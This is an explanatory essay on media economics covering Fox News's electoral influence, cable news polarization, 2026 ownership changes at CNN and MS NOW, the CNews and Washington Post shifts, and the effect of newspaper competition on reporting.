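The major broadcast networks usually had the lowest channel numbers, so a viewer flipping through channels often started there and reached channel 25 before channel 65. Cable operators tended to give new channels the next free number and rarely changed it later. So Fox News's number in a given town depended largely on when the local operator upgraded its equipment and reached a deal with Fox. Regulators also recognised that channel position mattered. When the FCC approved Comcast's merger with NBC Universal, it effectively required Comcast to move Bloomberg's news channel next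 to channels such as CNN and MSNBC.

*Bias in cable news*, the economists' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that moving Fox ten places toward the front of the lineup raised average viewing by about 1.7 minutes a week. A move of one standard deviation, roughly 15 places, added about 2.5 minutes, which raised the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote by about 0.3 percentage points.

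This method fails if cable operators gave Fox News better channel numbers in conservative towns. Martin and Yurukoglu found no sign of that. Fox's channel number was unrelated to Republican votes and donations in 1996, before the channel was widely available. It also did not predict how much satellite subscribers in the same zip code watched Fox. These subscribers resembled their neighbours with cable, but their channel numbers were the same nationwide, so the local cable numbering could not affect what they watched.

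The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.6 points. Comparisons within counties, which remove more local differences, give a similar estimate, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect of extra MSNBC viewing on the vote was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The result also applies specifically to people who watch more Fox because it is easier to find, and they probably have weaker political attachments than its most loyal viewers. An effect of 0.3 points for 2.5 minutes is equivalent to 7.2 points for an hour, but differences in channel number never changed average viewing by close to an hour.

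### Viewers who choose their news and are changed by it

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model that combines two processes: people choose channels that share their views, and the channels change those views. Suppose *r* is a viewer's position on a scale from left to right and *s* is a channel's position. The probability that the viewer watches the channel at all falls by

0.025(*s* − *r*)²

A distance of one unit lowers the probability by 2.5 percentage points, and a distance of two units lowers it by 10 points. For comparison, Fox and MSNBC were 4.3 units apart in 2008.

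Someone who watches one channel for *T* hours a week moves over a year to a new position,

*r*′ = (*r* + 0.052*Ts*) / (1 + 0.052*T*)

plus a random change that stands for everything else that affects political opinions. A viewer at 0 who watches one hour a week of a channel at 2 moves to about 0.1. The channel is then slightly closer to the viewer's own views, so the viewer is slightly more likely to watch it the following year. At each presidential election, everyone to the right of a cutoff votes Republican.

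The 0.052 measures the influence of viewing on voting, and the economists estimated it partly from the channel-number results. The overall correlation between viewing and voting also reflects viewers' choice of what to watch, so the economists attributed the rest of it to a taste for like-minded news.

The economists simulated 10,000 viewers over ten years. The distribution of opinion began with a single peak and developed separate peaks on the left and right, although an index of polarisation rose by only about 2.5%. When they removed viewers' preference for like-minded news, people watched channels from both sides and the distribution kept roughly one peak. In the model, slanted channels polarised viewers only if viewers chose channels that matched their views.

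Martin and Yurukoglu also simulated elections in which no cable system carried Fox News. The Republican vote share was 0.46 percentage points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because Fox gained viewers and moved right, and because its influence accumulated from year to year. MSNBC's change of format changed the 2008 vote share by less than 0.1 points, because the channel had fewer viewers and its slant was still close to CNN's.

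Independent evidence supports the first of these figures. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns where cable carried Fox in 2000 with towns where it did not. Nearly 40% of the towns they counted as lacking Fox actually had it. With more accurate data, their method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points, close to the simulated 0.46.

The larger figures for 2004 and 2008 can't be checked in the same way, because almost every cable system carried Fox by then. They depend on the model's assumption that influence builds up over the years, and on no other conservative channel replacing Fox. The model also assumes that slanted programmes never annoy viewers into moving the other way. On the other hand, it leaves out indirect effects, such as cable news changing the language of local newspapers.

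### Fox's distance from its largest possible audience

In the simulations, each of the three channels would have maximised its audience by taking a centrist position. CNN was close to that position, MSNBC after 2006 was well to the left of it, and Fox was far to the right.

Fox would have gained about 5 minutes of average weekly viewing in 2000 and 35 minutes in 2008 by moving to the centre, compared with an actual average of around 60 minutes. Most of the gain would have come from people who did not watch Fox at all. In 2008, Fox was slightly to the right even of the position that would have won Republicans the most votes. A channel that moves too far right loses moderate viewers and can no longer persuade them.

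This looks like a supply-side cause of slant, with an owner giving up viewers for political influence. The summary in Microeconomic Insights likewise says the evidence suggests that owners care about political outcomes, but the original paper is more cautious and gives three reasons why Fox's position may have been profitable.

Cable fees are probably the most important. Cable companies pay channels for the right to carry them, and these fees made up 64% of Fox's revenue in 2015. A company that already carries CNN has little reason to pay much for a second channel like it, but losing the only conservative channel could cost it subscribers. If the other 36% of Fox's revenue came from advertising and rose in proportion to viewing, a 35-minute gain on a base of 60 would increase total revenue by 21%. If the move to the centre also cut cable fees by a third, the loss would cancel that increase.

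Cable companies want a bundle that appeals to every kind of household, so they value channels that differ from one another. The fees they pay channels can thus have the same effect as subscription prices in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, where newspapers differ so that they can charge more.

The second reason is that advertisers pay more for some viewers than for others, so a smaller audience can be worth more than a larger one. The third is that the simulation moved one channel at a time while holding its rivals fixed. If Fox had moved toward CNN, CNN could have moved as well, and Fox might have gained fewer viewers than the simulation predicts.

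Another limitation is that, in the model, political distance affects whether people watch a channel but not how many hours they watch. If a strong slant makes loyal viewers stay longer, the position with the largest average audience may be less centrist than estimated. The evidence that Fox gave up potential viewers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gave up money.

### A competitor to the right of Fox

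The simulations also did not include a channel to the right of Fox. Such a rival reduces the benefit of moving to the centre, as Hotelling's line illustrates. Suppose 100 viewers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each watching the nearest channel, with CNN at 40 and Fox at 70. Fox gets the 45 viewers to the right of 55. If it moves to 60, it gets 50. With another channel at 90, Fox gets 25 viewers at either position, because moving to 60 loses it as many viewers on its right as it gains on its left.

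Fox faced a conservative rival after the November 2020 presidential election. On election night, Fox was the first network to project that Joe Biden had won Arizona, which angered many of its viewers. Newsmax, a much smaller channel, treated the result as unsettled and gained viewers. Some Fox programmes aired false claims that machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had rigged the vote, and Dominion sued Fox for defamation.

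Dominion's court filings, which became public in February 2023, quote messages among Fox employees about this competition. Two days after the election, the host Tucker Carlson wrote to his producer that "an alternative like newsmax could be devastating to us." The network's president wrote that Newsmax's surge could not be ignored. When a Fox reporter publicly corrected a claim by President Trump about Dominion, Carlson told colleagues she should lose her job and mentioned the company's falling share price.

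Dominion chose these messages to support its case, and they don't show how many viewers Fox would have lost by rejecting the claims. But they are direct evidence that prominent people at Fox feared accurate reporting could send part of the audience to a rival that would confirm what those viewers already believed. Researchers can only infer such a motive from statistical studies.

Competition did not have the effect here that Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model predicts for election results. *Love Fox?* (Lempinen, 2023) cites a poll in which nearly two-thirds of Republicans still believed, more than two years later, that Biden had won through fraud. If viewers reject the evidence that a report was false, a channel's reputation does not suffer for broadcasting it. A rival willing to repeat the false report can then make it harder for the channel to correct itself.

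Viewers did not penalize Fox for its coverage of Dominion, but in April 2023 Fox agreed to pay $787.5 million to settle Dominion's defamation claims. The risk of such payments may discourage provably false statements about a company, but defamation law rarely applies to other kinds of slant.

### Three channels, roughly two viewpoints

Later researchers measured slant in other ways and found that the gap kept growing. Eunji Kim, Yphtach Lelkes and Joshua McCrain identified the people who appeared on the three channels for at least ten hours in total between January 2010 and August 2020, and scored each person by the politicians they had donated to. They measured a channel's slant at a given time as the average score of the people on screen.

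For years Fox was to the right of CNN and MSNBC, but all three tended to move in the same direction, according to Reissman's *Cable News Networks Have Grown More Polarized, Study Finds*. After the 2016 election, events that moved Fox to the right moved the other two to the left. The gap was widest in prime time and much smaller in the morning and afternoon. McCrain told the University of Utah that the channels may compete for viewers more through the slant of their prime-time shows than through the quality of their reporting.

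Channels can also differ in which subjects they cover, or in the words they use to cover the same subjects. In *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news*, Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues (2025) studied these differences separately, using 13.4 million segments from about ten years of cable and broadcast news. They sorted the segments into 24 topics and compared how much airtime each channel gave to each topic. For example, Fox gave more time to immigration and taxes, and MSNBC gave more to abortion.

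To compare language within a topic, researchers calculated how often a listener could tell which of two channels was speaking from a single word or two-word phrase. A score of 0.50 means the listener can only guess. Small increases above that matter because a listener hears many phrases. In earlier research on speeches in Congress, a score of 0.54 meant that a listener could identify the speaker's party from one minute of speech with a probability of 73%.

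In 2013, Fox's language differed from CNN's and MSNBC's no more than those two differed from each other. By 2023, Fox had moved far from both, while CNN and MSNBC had become more alike in topics and language. The three competing channels therefore offered closer to two viewpoints than three. This would follow from Steiner's argument if Fox alone served its side of the audience and the other side was large enough for two channels to share, though Hosseinmardi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

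Unlike the cable news channels, the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC covered similar topics in similar language on their national newscasts throughout the period, despite having three different owners. They are free to watch over the air and try to reach a broad audience, so they have less reason to specialise than a channel that cable companies pay to carry. But they also have much less news airtime to fill, so the difference in how they earn money may not be the only cause.

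### How few viewers cross over

Pew Research Center surveys show that Fox and MSNBC had a similar mix of Republican and Democratic viewers in the early 2000s. Their audiences diverged around the middle of the decade, as the channels moved apart politically.

Surveys don't reliably measure how much people watch, so Broockman and Kalla (2025) linked viewing records to political data in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*. About 15% of Americans watched more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Most of these viewers watched mainly one partisan channel and stayed with it over time.

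An earlier version of the study, which Lempinen summarises, gives figures by party. Among registered Republicans who watched more than eight hours of Fox a month, only 13% also saw at least one hour of national broadcast news. The corresponding figure for Democrats who watched CNN and MSNBC was 36%. In both parties, fewer than 10% watched four hours of the other side's channels.

Partisan sorting was more common on television than online. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* that 17% of Americans had partisan-segregated news diets through television, compared with about 4% online.

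People also choose channels for reasons other than agreement. Weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party made up more than half of partisan channels' audience. Broockman and Kalla argue that these viewers come for a channel's other features and then keep watching out of habit. This would help explain why Martin and Yurukoglu found that viewers are not very sensitive to slant, and why Sinclair's new stations lost few viewers. The channels are also more likely to influence these viewers, who have more room to change their minds than committed partisans do.

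Broockman and Kalla tested whether the other side's news would affect people who normally avoid it. EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight* explains that in September 2020 they paid a randomly chosen group of regular Fox viewers to watch CNN during prime time. After a month, according to Lempinen, these viewers reported a broad shift in their political opinions. They could already have switched to CNN at any time at no extra cost, so having both channels available had not been enough to produce this effect.

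Fewer Americans now watch broadcast news, which draws viewers from both political sides. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the share of adults who mainly watched broadcast news fell from about 35% in 2016 to 25% in 2023, while the share who mainly watched cable stayed at about 15%.

### Audiences and owners in late 2026

Fox still has the largest audience of the three channels. In October 2026 it averaged 1.01 million viewers over the full day, compared with 588,000 for MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) and 402,000 for CNN (Porter 2026, *TV Ratings*). Fox also had the largest cable audience on midterm election night in November (Keys 2026, *Fox News leads cable election ratings, social media engagement*).

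But Fox's October audience was 27% smaller than a year earlier, and its audience aged 25 to 54 was the smallest in 25 years (Katz 2026, *Fox News Ratings Plunge 27% in October*). Both rivals gained viewers. Porter notes that commentators have linked the fall to President Trump's low approval ratings, although audience figures can't show why people stopped watching. Few viewers cross over between channels, so many who left Fox may have turned off the news instead of switching to CNN. An audience can evidently change a lot in a year for reasons other than a channel's slant, which makes it hard for managers to learn from ratings what their viewers want.

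The three channels still have separate owners. Fox News belongs to Fox Corporation, where a family settlement in September 2025 left Lachlan Murdoch in control. Comcast spun off MS NOW in January 2026 as part of a new company, Versant. Paramount acquired CNN on 6 October 2026, when it completed its takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery and became Skydance, according to PBS News' *After tumultuous fight, Paramount completes takeover of Warner Bros* (2026).

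Martin and Yurukoglu estimated the largest swing in the Republican vote share that a single owner of all three channels could produce. They calculated the share if a channel took the position most helpful to Republicans, then subtracted the share if it took the position most helpful to Democrats.

| Election | CNN alone | Fox News alone | MSNBC alone | One owner of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
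| 2000 | 3.2 points | 1.3 points | 0.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 2004 | 14.6 points | 9.6 points | 4.1 points | 21.2 points |
| 2008 | 18.6 points | 15.7 points | 5.6 points | 28.9 points |

CNN had the most potential influence because its large audience held a range of political views. Fox was already close to the position most helpful to Republicans, so nearly all of its 15.7 points of potential influence are votes Republicans could have lost if Fox had moved left. A single owner of all the channels could have swung the 2008 vote by about one and a half times as much as CNN's owner could alone.

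These are worst cases, in which an owner ignores ratings and viewers never become suspicious of a channel that changes sides. Separate ownership protects voters when the owners disagree, or when at least some of them care more about profit than elections. But three owners who all favoured the same party and cared only about elections could produce much the same swing as one.

Skydance's purchase goes less far than the simulation, because Skydance owns only one of the three cable channels, CNN. But it also owns CBS News, so CNN and a national broadcast newsroom now have the same owner. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that CNN's choice of topics differed more from that of CBS in 2022 than in 2012. An owner that cares only about audience size has some reason to preserve that difference. One that wants to cut costs could have the two newsrooms share reporting, and one with political aims could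 shift the coverage of both in the same direction.

The government may also have more influence over an owner with many other businesses, because such an owner has more to gain from official goodwill than an independent news channel does. *CNN Enters A New Era Under Skydance* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the family of Skydance's chief executive, David Ellison, is on good terms with President Trump, whose administration moved to bar CNN from the White House in September 2026.

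Ellison has promised editorial independence, and CNN and CBS News have kept separate editors-in-chief, Mark Thompson and Bari Weiss. To settle an antitrust dispute with 12 state attorneys general, Paramount Skydance made commitments that include a board to monitor the independence of both newsrooms (CBS News, *Paramount Skydance reaches antitrust deal with states over Warner Bros. Discovery purchase*, 2026). The board will have five current or retired journalists with at least ten years' experience, but Skydance's own directors will appoint them and receive their reports.

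## Owners who changed a political line: CNews and The Washington Post

Two billionaires have changed the political line of a major news outlet in the past decade, over objections from many of its journalists. Vincent Bolloré took control of the French television group Canal+ in 2015 and moved its news channel, now called CNews, far to the right. The channel lost viewers at first, but ten years later it was the most-watched news channel in France. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of The Washington Post, stopped the paper from endorsing a presidential candidate in October 2024, and about a tenth of its subscribers cancelled within days. When the changes began, CNews had a small audience that watched for free, while the Post had about 2.5 million paying subscribers who could cancel.

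### Measuring slant by who is invited

Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Bias in the Media*, measured the slant of French broadcasters from 2002 to 2020 by the politics of their guests. An earlier version, *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2024), describes the data, which cover 2.1 million programmes, including talk shows and entertainment, on 12 television channels and six radio stations.

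The economists identified politicians from lists of candidates and government appointees. They classified other politically active guests using lists of speakers at party summer conferences, contributors to think tanks with party ties and signatories of public endorsements. They sorted guests with a known leaning into six groups, from the radical left to the radical right, whose main party is Marine Le Pen's National Rally. They estimated each guest's airtime by dividing the length of the programme by the number of guests. This estimate closely matched time on screen as measured by face recognition, but it doesn't distinguish a hostile interview from a friendly one.

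Left-wing parties' share of political guests' airtime differed widely between outlets. It was about 40% on the news channel LCI and more than 60% on the cultural channel ARTE. Both channels broadcast to the whole country, so the gap can't come from local voters, who accounted for the differences among American newspapers in 2005. It could come from the channels' policies or their journalists.

To separate the two, the economists followed 4,456 presenters and reporters who appeared on more than one outlet. Their model is

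*y* = *α* + *γ* + *τ* + *ε*

where *y* is the share of airtime that a journalist gives to one political group, *α* is the journalist's own tendency, *γ* is the outlet's influence during a two-year period, *τ* covers the news and the audience at that hour, and *ε* is chance. Suppose that right-wing guests get 40% of political airtime on one channel and 60% on another, and that journalists who move from the first to the second raise the right's share in their own programmes by 16 points. The channels then account for 16 of the 20 points, and differences between their journalists account for 4.

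The economists report shares of variance, which depend on squared differences. In this example, the channels' share is 16²/20², or 64%, and the journalists' share is 4²/20², or 4%. The other 32% arises because journalists who favour the right tend to work for the channel that favours it.

In the 2025 version, outlet-level decisions explain about three-fourths of the differences in political coverage, and journalists' own preferences explain little. In the 2024 version, when journalists moved to an outlet where the right's share of political airtime was 10 percentage points higher, the right's share in their own programmes quickly rose by about 8 points. That share had not been rising in the weeks before the move, so it is unlikely that they moved because their politics had already changed.

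An outlet's decision may not be its owner's. The model adjusts for who is watching television at a given hour, but not for each channel's regular viewers, so it also counts an editor's catering to those viewers as an outlet-level influence. Groups with several outlets provide better evidence about owners. Their outlets differed in how much politics they covered but tended to favour the same political side, whereas Steiner's argument predicts that an owner's outlets would favour different sides.

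### The takeover of Canal+

Bolloré gained control of Canal+ through its parent company, Vivendi. He held just over 14% of Vivendi's shares in April 2015, but a French law that gives long-term shareholders double votes raised his voting power to 26%. At the time, the group owned three channels in the study: Canal+, C8 and the news channel i-Télé. Journalists at i-Télé went on strike for 31 days in 2016, and the group renamed the channel CNews in February 2017.

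Cagé and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare the three channels with the other 15 outlets before and after the takeover. Before 2015, the radical right's share of political guests' airtime had followed similar trends in both groups. It then rose more on Bolloré's channels (see table). The share on the other outlets was 7.6%.

| Comparison | April 2015 to August 2017 | September 2017 to August 2019 |
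|---|---|---|
| All programmes | +2.0 points | +5.3 points |
| The same journalists on the same channel | +1.7 points | +3.2 points |

The rise on CNews alone was much larger than the figures in the table, which average three channels and stop a season earlier. *Hosting Media Bias*, an earlier paper by Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2022), puts the rise at nearly 15 points between the 2013–14 season, when the figure was 7.4%, and the 2019–20 season.

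Rival television channels might have distorted the comparison by copying Bolloré's channels or moving away from them after the takeover, so the economists compared the three channels with radio stations alone. The result was much the same. They also checked whether left-wing guests had boycotted the channels, which would have left more room for the right, and found that these guests were no more likely than other political guests to stop appearing.

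The increase was smaller when the economists counted only politicians. French rules at the time limited speaking time for politicians but not for politically active commentators, so a channel could shift its line partly by inviting more of these commentators.

### Who left and who complied

Cagé and colleagues found that many journalists left Bolloré's channels after the takeover. On other outlets, a journalist had about a 51% chance of still appearing a year later. On Bolloré's channels, the takeover lowered the chance by 15 percentage points overall and by nearly 25 points in 2016. Journalists who interviewed political guests or worked on newscasts were the most likely to leave. Men, producers and those who had already invited more radical-right guests were more likely to stay.

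Most of those who left did not reappear on any of the 18 outlets within a year. The economists traced 252 people who had disappeared from Bolloré's channels, and 16% of them had left the media industry. Some others still worked for Bolloré's group, but off air. Those who moved to another outlet in the study generally went to one with fewer right-wing guests.

The journalists who stayed changed whom they invited. Their programmes moved by 3.2 points in the later period, about 60% of the total change (see table). New staff and changes in who was on air probably account for most of the rest. The 2025 version adds salary data and finds that the new owner paid almost nothing for this compliance, which Cagé and colleagues attribute to journalists' weak bargaining position in a shrinking industry. Gentzkow and Shapiro had calculated that an American publisher could afford to replace reporters whose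 politics didn't suit readers. Staff were no greater obstacle to the new owner of Canal+, even though the owner's politics didn't suit the existing audience.

### CNews finds an audience

CNews and Canal+ both lost viewers relative to other channels after the takeover, so the change at first looked like a commercial mistake. The 2024 version concludes that the move to the right probably reflected Bolloré's preferences, not the audience's.

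CNews's later record complicates that conclusion. Its audience share has risen from 1% when it launched under its new name in 2017 to an average of 3.4% now, according to *Bolloré's CNews gives far-right a bullhorn as French presidential election looms* (Rose and Stargardter, 2026). That is small for television as a whole but large for a news channel. In 2025, CNews made a profit and was the most-watched of France's four main news channels. Its audience has slipped in 2026, as the Iran war has drawn viewers to its rivals.

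*French media regulator issues €200,000 fine against CNews for on-air remarks* (Brice, 2026) reports that Bolloré says his outlets cover subjects ignored elsewhere and respond to audience demand. The ratings partly support him. Viewership doubled after Éric Zemmour, an anti-immigration commentator who later ran for president, arrived, and by 2025 the ratings were as good as a profit-seeking owner would want. But an owner interested only in profit might not have waited so long for that result. CNews also replaced much of its field reporting with cheaper panel discussions, so it needed fewer viewers to break even. Sinclair's shared segments in the United States had a similar advantage.

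The demand may also have grown after the channel changed. Support for the radical right rose strongly in France over the same period. Surveys show that CNews's viewers were to the left of the French average in 2013 and to its right after the takeover. But the surveys did not follow the same people, so they can't show whether the channel changed its viewers' minds or lost those viewers and attracted others.

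Not all of Bolloré's outlets gained from a move to the right. When he acquired the *Journal du Dimanche*, a Sunday newspaper, he appointed an editor who supported Zemmour. The staff went on strike for 40 days in 2023, and about 60 journalists then left. According to the International Press Institute's article *France*, the paper's circulation has fallen from over 200,000 to under 100,000, with much of the fall since the takeover. The paper had existing buyers who could stop paying, which makes it a closer parallel to The Washington Post than CNews is.

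### France's pluralism rules in 2026

American regulators have mostly tried to protect diversity across outlets by limiting ownership. France also requires diversity within each broadcaster. Under a 1986 law, the regulator, Arcom, reserves about a third of politicians' speaking time for the president and government. It divides the rest among the parties according to their election results, poll ratings and similar measures.

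In February 2024, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that Arcom must consider everyone who speaks on a channel, not only politicians. Arcom now looks for a clear and lasting imbalance over at least a month of a news channel's output, and does not have to label each speaker politically. Also in 2024, it declined to renew C8's over-the-air licence, which expired in February 2025.

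Arcom applied the wider test to CNews after a complaint from Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group. Arcom staff watched 168 hours of the channel's most popular programmes from March 2025. On the five most common themes, including security and the war in Ukraine, speakers largely agreed with one another in more than three-quarters of segments, according to Arcom's *Decision of 12 June 2026 issuing a formal notice* (2026). Yet Arcom had found no significant breach of the older rule on politicians' speaking time in the first quarter of 2025, so a channel could evidently satisfy that rule while presenting mostly one side.

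Arcom ordered CNews to comply with pluralism rules, the last step before a financial penalty (Puremédias 2026, *Un traitement univoque de l'actualité*). CNews called the order an unjustified infringement of free expression and said it would go to court (Rose 2026, *French watchdog orders conservative news channel CNews to comply with pluralism rules*). On 9 July, Arcom issued a second notice, over political balance during the municipal election period (Burnod 2026, *CNews : mise en demeure pour manquement au pluralisme politique en période électorale*). It judged a report and a debate too favourable to Rachida Dati, who was a candidate. Arcom's chairman, Martin Ajdari, said the next day that he had no intention of closing the channel (RTL 2026, *Aucune intention de fermer CNews*). Later that month, Arcom fined CNews €200,000 for remarks about immigration and culture, and the channel said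 it would appeal.

The rules also protect the party that CNews is accused of favouring. In June, Arcom ordered the public broadcaster Radio France to give the National Rally fairer treatment. Electron Libre reports that nearly 60% of the party's speaking time on France Inter, and more than 70% on France Info, had gone out between midnight and 6 a.m. The older method of adding up politicians' minutes would have missed what people other than politicians said on CNews and how few people were listening to Radio France at those hours.

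Arcom announced in *Plurality of thought and opinion* (2026) that it would monitor all four national news channels before the coming elections, including the presidential election in April 2027. A regulator that judges the balance of opinion has the kind of discretion over broadcasters that worries opponents of the FCC's case-by-case reviews.

### The Washington Post's endorsement and opinion policy

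Bezos bought The Washington Post in 2013. Since 1976, the paper had backed the Democrat in every presidential election except 1988, when it endorsed nobody. Its editorial staff had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris for 2024, but on 25 October, eleven days before the election, publisher William Lewis announced that the Post would no longer endorse presidential candidates. The paper's own reporters wrote that Bezos had made the decision.

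Bezos wrote in the Post to defend its decision not to endorse a presidential candidate, arguing that endorsements don't change elections but make newspapers look biased. Critics suspected that he wanted to protect his other businesses, which include large government contractors. Executives of his rocket company, Blue Origin, met Donald Trump on the day of the announcement. Bezos denied any bargain.

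Within four days, about 250,000 people, or about 10% of the paper's paid circulation, had cancelled their digital subscriptions, NPR's David Folkenflik reported. Several columnists resigned, and three editorial board members gave up their seats.

In February 2025, Bezos announced that the opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets" every day and leave opposing views to other publications. The policy did not cover the news pages. The opinion editor, David Shipley, left, and NPR reported more than 75,000 further subscription cancellations within two days.

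The timing leaves little doubt that Bezos's decisions caused most of these cancellations, because a newspaper in long-term decline doesn't lose a tenth of its subscribers in four days. The lasting effect on subscriptions is harder to establish. The figures leave out people who joined or came back, and some of those who left might have cancelled later anyway.

The Post was also losing money before the endorsement decision. It lost about $77 million in 2023 and $100 million in 2024, according to press reports. If the 250,000 subscribers had paid an average of $100 a year, the paper would lose $25 million a year from their departure, which is a serious loss for the Post but not for Bezos. In February 2026, the Post laid off about a third of its staff. Its executive editor, Matt Murray, told employees that traffic from search engines had fallen by nearly half in three years, partly because of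 generative AI. The change in political line therefore can't explain the layoffs on its own, although the lost subscriptions left the paper less able to absorb its other losses.

The New York Times, which endorsed Harris, gained about 350,000 digital subscribers in the last three months of 2024, so the decline was not industry-wide. Nobody has shown how many of those subscribers came from the Post.

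### Why the two audiences reacted differently

Both owners said they were serving neglected views. Bezos wrote that support for free markets and personal liberties was "underserved" in news opinion, and Bolloré says much the same of CNews's subjects. But the Post would have had to find new subscribers faster than it lost old ones, and its new position had an established competitor in the opinion pages of The Wall Street Journal. CNews had no close competitor among French news channels and, with a share of about 1%, few viewers to lose.

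Payment probably mattered too, as it may have in the contrast between newspaper readers and Sinclair's viewers. Cancelling a subscription is also a way to protest. Readers of the Post reacted to the absence of a single editorial and the owner's part in it, before the paper's coverage had changed. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model leaves out this kind of reaction because it assumes that readers respond only to the slant of what they read.

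The comparison also covers a longer period for CNews than for the Post. CNews looked like a failure in its first years, and the Post's new opinion policy is less than two years old. The Post may yet find new readers, but it started with much more to lose than CNews did.

### Whether the range of viewpoints widened

The takeover probably widened the range of views available on French television. Before the takeover, radical-right guests had less than a tenth of political airtime on the main channels. Viewers who preferred a conventional news channel to CNews could still watch BFM TV, LCI and the public channel franceinfo. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that CNews's supporters argue the channel adds to diversity simply by existing.

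CNews added less viewpoint diversity to the French media as a whole than to television. *FrIdéo* (2026), a study that scores the ideology of 30 French outlets, places CNews almost level with the conservative newspaper *Le Figaro* and well to the left of the magazine *Valeurs actuelles*. CNews brought to free television a position already available in print. That still matters because far more French people get daily news from television than from newspapers.

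While the range of views across channels widened, the range within CNews narrowed. Philippe Bilger, a conservative commentator whom CNews dropped in January 2026, had criticised Israel's conduct in Gaza and defended the judges who convicted former president Nicolas Sarkozy. He told Reuters that he agreed with 90% of what he heard on the channel but found "only one accepted line of thought." Arcom and CNews's supporters can both be right, because Arcom is judging diversity within the channel and the supporters are judging it across channels. In a summary of their research for CEPR, a network of economists, Cagé and her colleagues argue that France needs both kinds of diversity, because most people rely on only a few news sources.

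CNews may also have changed what its rivals cover. Its chief executive, Serge Nedjar, says that every channel now discusses subjects CNews championed, such as immigration and crime. A former presenter told Reuters that competitors would switch to a CNews story within minutes. If they are right, the channels now cover more of the same subjects, though they may still differ in what they say about them.

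The Post's changes probably did not widen the range of views available in the United States, though no study has yet measured the effect. Another large national newspaper already had free-market opinion pages, and the new policy removed opposing views from the Post. Bezos argued that a newspaper no longer needs to cover all views because the internet does that job. Readers can find those views online, but a subscriber who reads opinion only in the Post will see fewer of them.

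## Television and internet competition for newspapers

New newspapers, television stations and websites take revenue from outlets that pay for reporting, so a market with more outlets can have less varied news. When another local daily entered a French market, the existing papers cut their newsrooms by about a fifth to a third. American papers cut local news when television arrived, and political news when Craigslist took their classified advertising. The number of outlets, the variety of what they publish and the variety of what one person reads therefore don't always rise or fall together.

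### A second local paper in France

A story costs about the same to report whether 5,000 people read it or 50,000. Suppose a town's readers and advertisers bring in €6 million a year after printing and delivery. A paper spends €2 million a year before it hires any journalists, and each journalist costs €50,000. A single paper can afford 80 journalists. If a second paper takes half the revenue without attracting any new readers, each paper has €1 million left for reporting and can afford 20 journalists, so the town has only 40 in total.

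If the second paper attracts enough new readers to raise total revenue to €8 million, each paper can afford 40 journalists, and the town has 80 again. But if 20 journalists from each paper cover the same council meetings and trials, the town gets only as much distinct reporting as 60 journalists would produce without overlap.

*Media competition, information provision and political participation* (Cagé, 2019) tests this on French local newspapers from 1944 to 2014. It compares départements (French counties) where a newspaper entered with similar ones where none did in the same years. The two groups had followed similar trends before the entry. The table's estimates, which cover 287 newspapers, come from *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition* (Cagé, 2017), her summary of an earlier draft.

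| Measure | Change after another paper enters |
|---|---|
| Circulation of existing papers | Nearly 20% lower |
| Revenue of existing papers | 38–43% lower |
| Journalists at existing papers | 19–35% lower |
| Journalists in the whole département | No overall increase |
| Amount of hard news per paper (2005–2012) | 25–32% lower |
| Turnout in mayoral elections | About 0.3 percentage points lower |

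Some journalists moved from the old paper to the new one, where they often covered the same events. Where people had similar tastes, existing papers lost half their journalists after a new one entered. In the published version, entry had little effect in départements with more varied populations, presumably because the new paper found its own readers there, as it does in Steiner's model when the minority is large enough.

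Cagé measured how much news the papers printed, not their slant, so some of the new papers may have added a political viewpoint while reducing the amount of reporting. She considers competition essential to pluralism and does not recommend reducing it. She suggests joint operating agreements and a non-profit legal status for news organisations.

Results from other studies differ from the finding on turnout. *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) found that new papers in medium-sized and large Italian cities between 1993 and 2010 raised turnout in municipal elections and made city governments more efficient. Gentzkow and colleagues found that American newspapers also raised turnout, but that most of the effect came from the first paper in a market. A paper adds less information when the market already has one, which may explain why the American and French results differ. The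 Italian result is harder to explain, so the effect of an additional paper on turnout remains uncertain.

### Competitors without local news

A competitor that offers no local news can still reduce local reporting, because newspapers sell local and national news together. Suppose a household values a paper's national news at $4 a month and its local news at $3, and a subscription costs $5 a month. The household subscribes. If television then offers national news for free, the paper is worth only $3 to the household, so it cancels. The household no longer gets the paper's local news, and the paper loses revenue that paid for local reporters.

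Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson (2024), in *Media Competition and News Diets*, studied this effect with data on American newspapers from 1944 to 1964. Television reached some places years before others, partly because the FCC stopped issuing new station licences between 1948 and 1952. When television arrived, newspapers lost readers and advertising and responded by printing less, especially local news. In a 2020 version of the study, Angelucci and colleagues found that evening papers suffered most, probably because their readers could now watch television at that time of day instead.

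Television gave each town another source of national news but reduced its local coverage. Congressional election results also came to resemble presidential results more closely, which suggests that voters with less local news relied more on national party labels.

Local papers instead increased their focus on local coverage when The New York Times expanded its distribution across the country, Lisa George and Joel Waldfogel reported in 2006. Unlike television, which was free and appealed to almost everyone, the Times charged for its paper and appealed to a limited group of readers, so local papers may have kept enough revenue to specialise.

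Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, provides a cleaner test of how lost revenue affects newspapers because it carried no news. It reached different American counties at different times between 1995 and 2009. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) compared papers that had relied heavily on classified advertising with those that had relied on it less, before and after Craigslist arrived. This comparison separates Craigslist's effect from the internet's other effects on newspapers.

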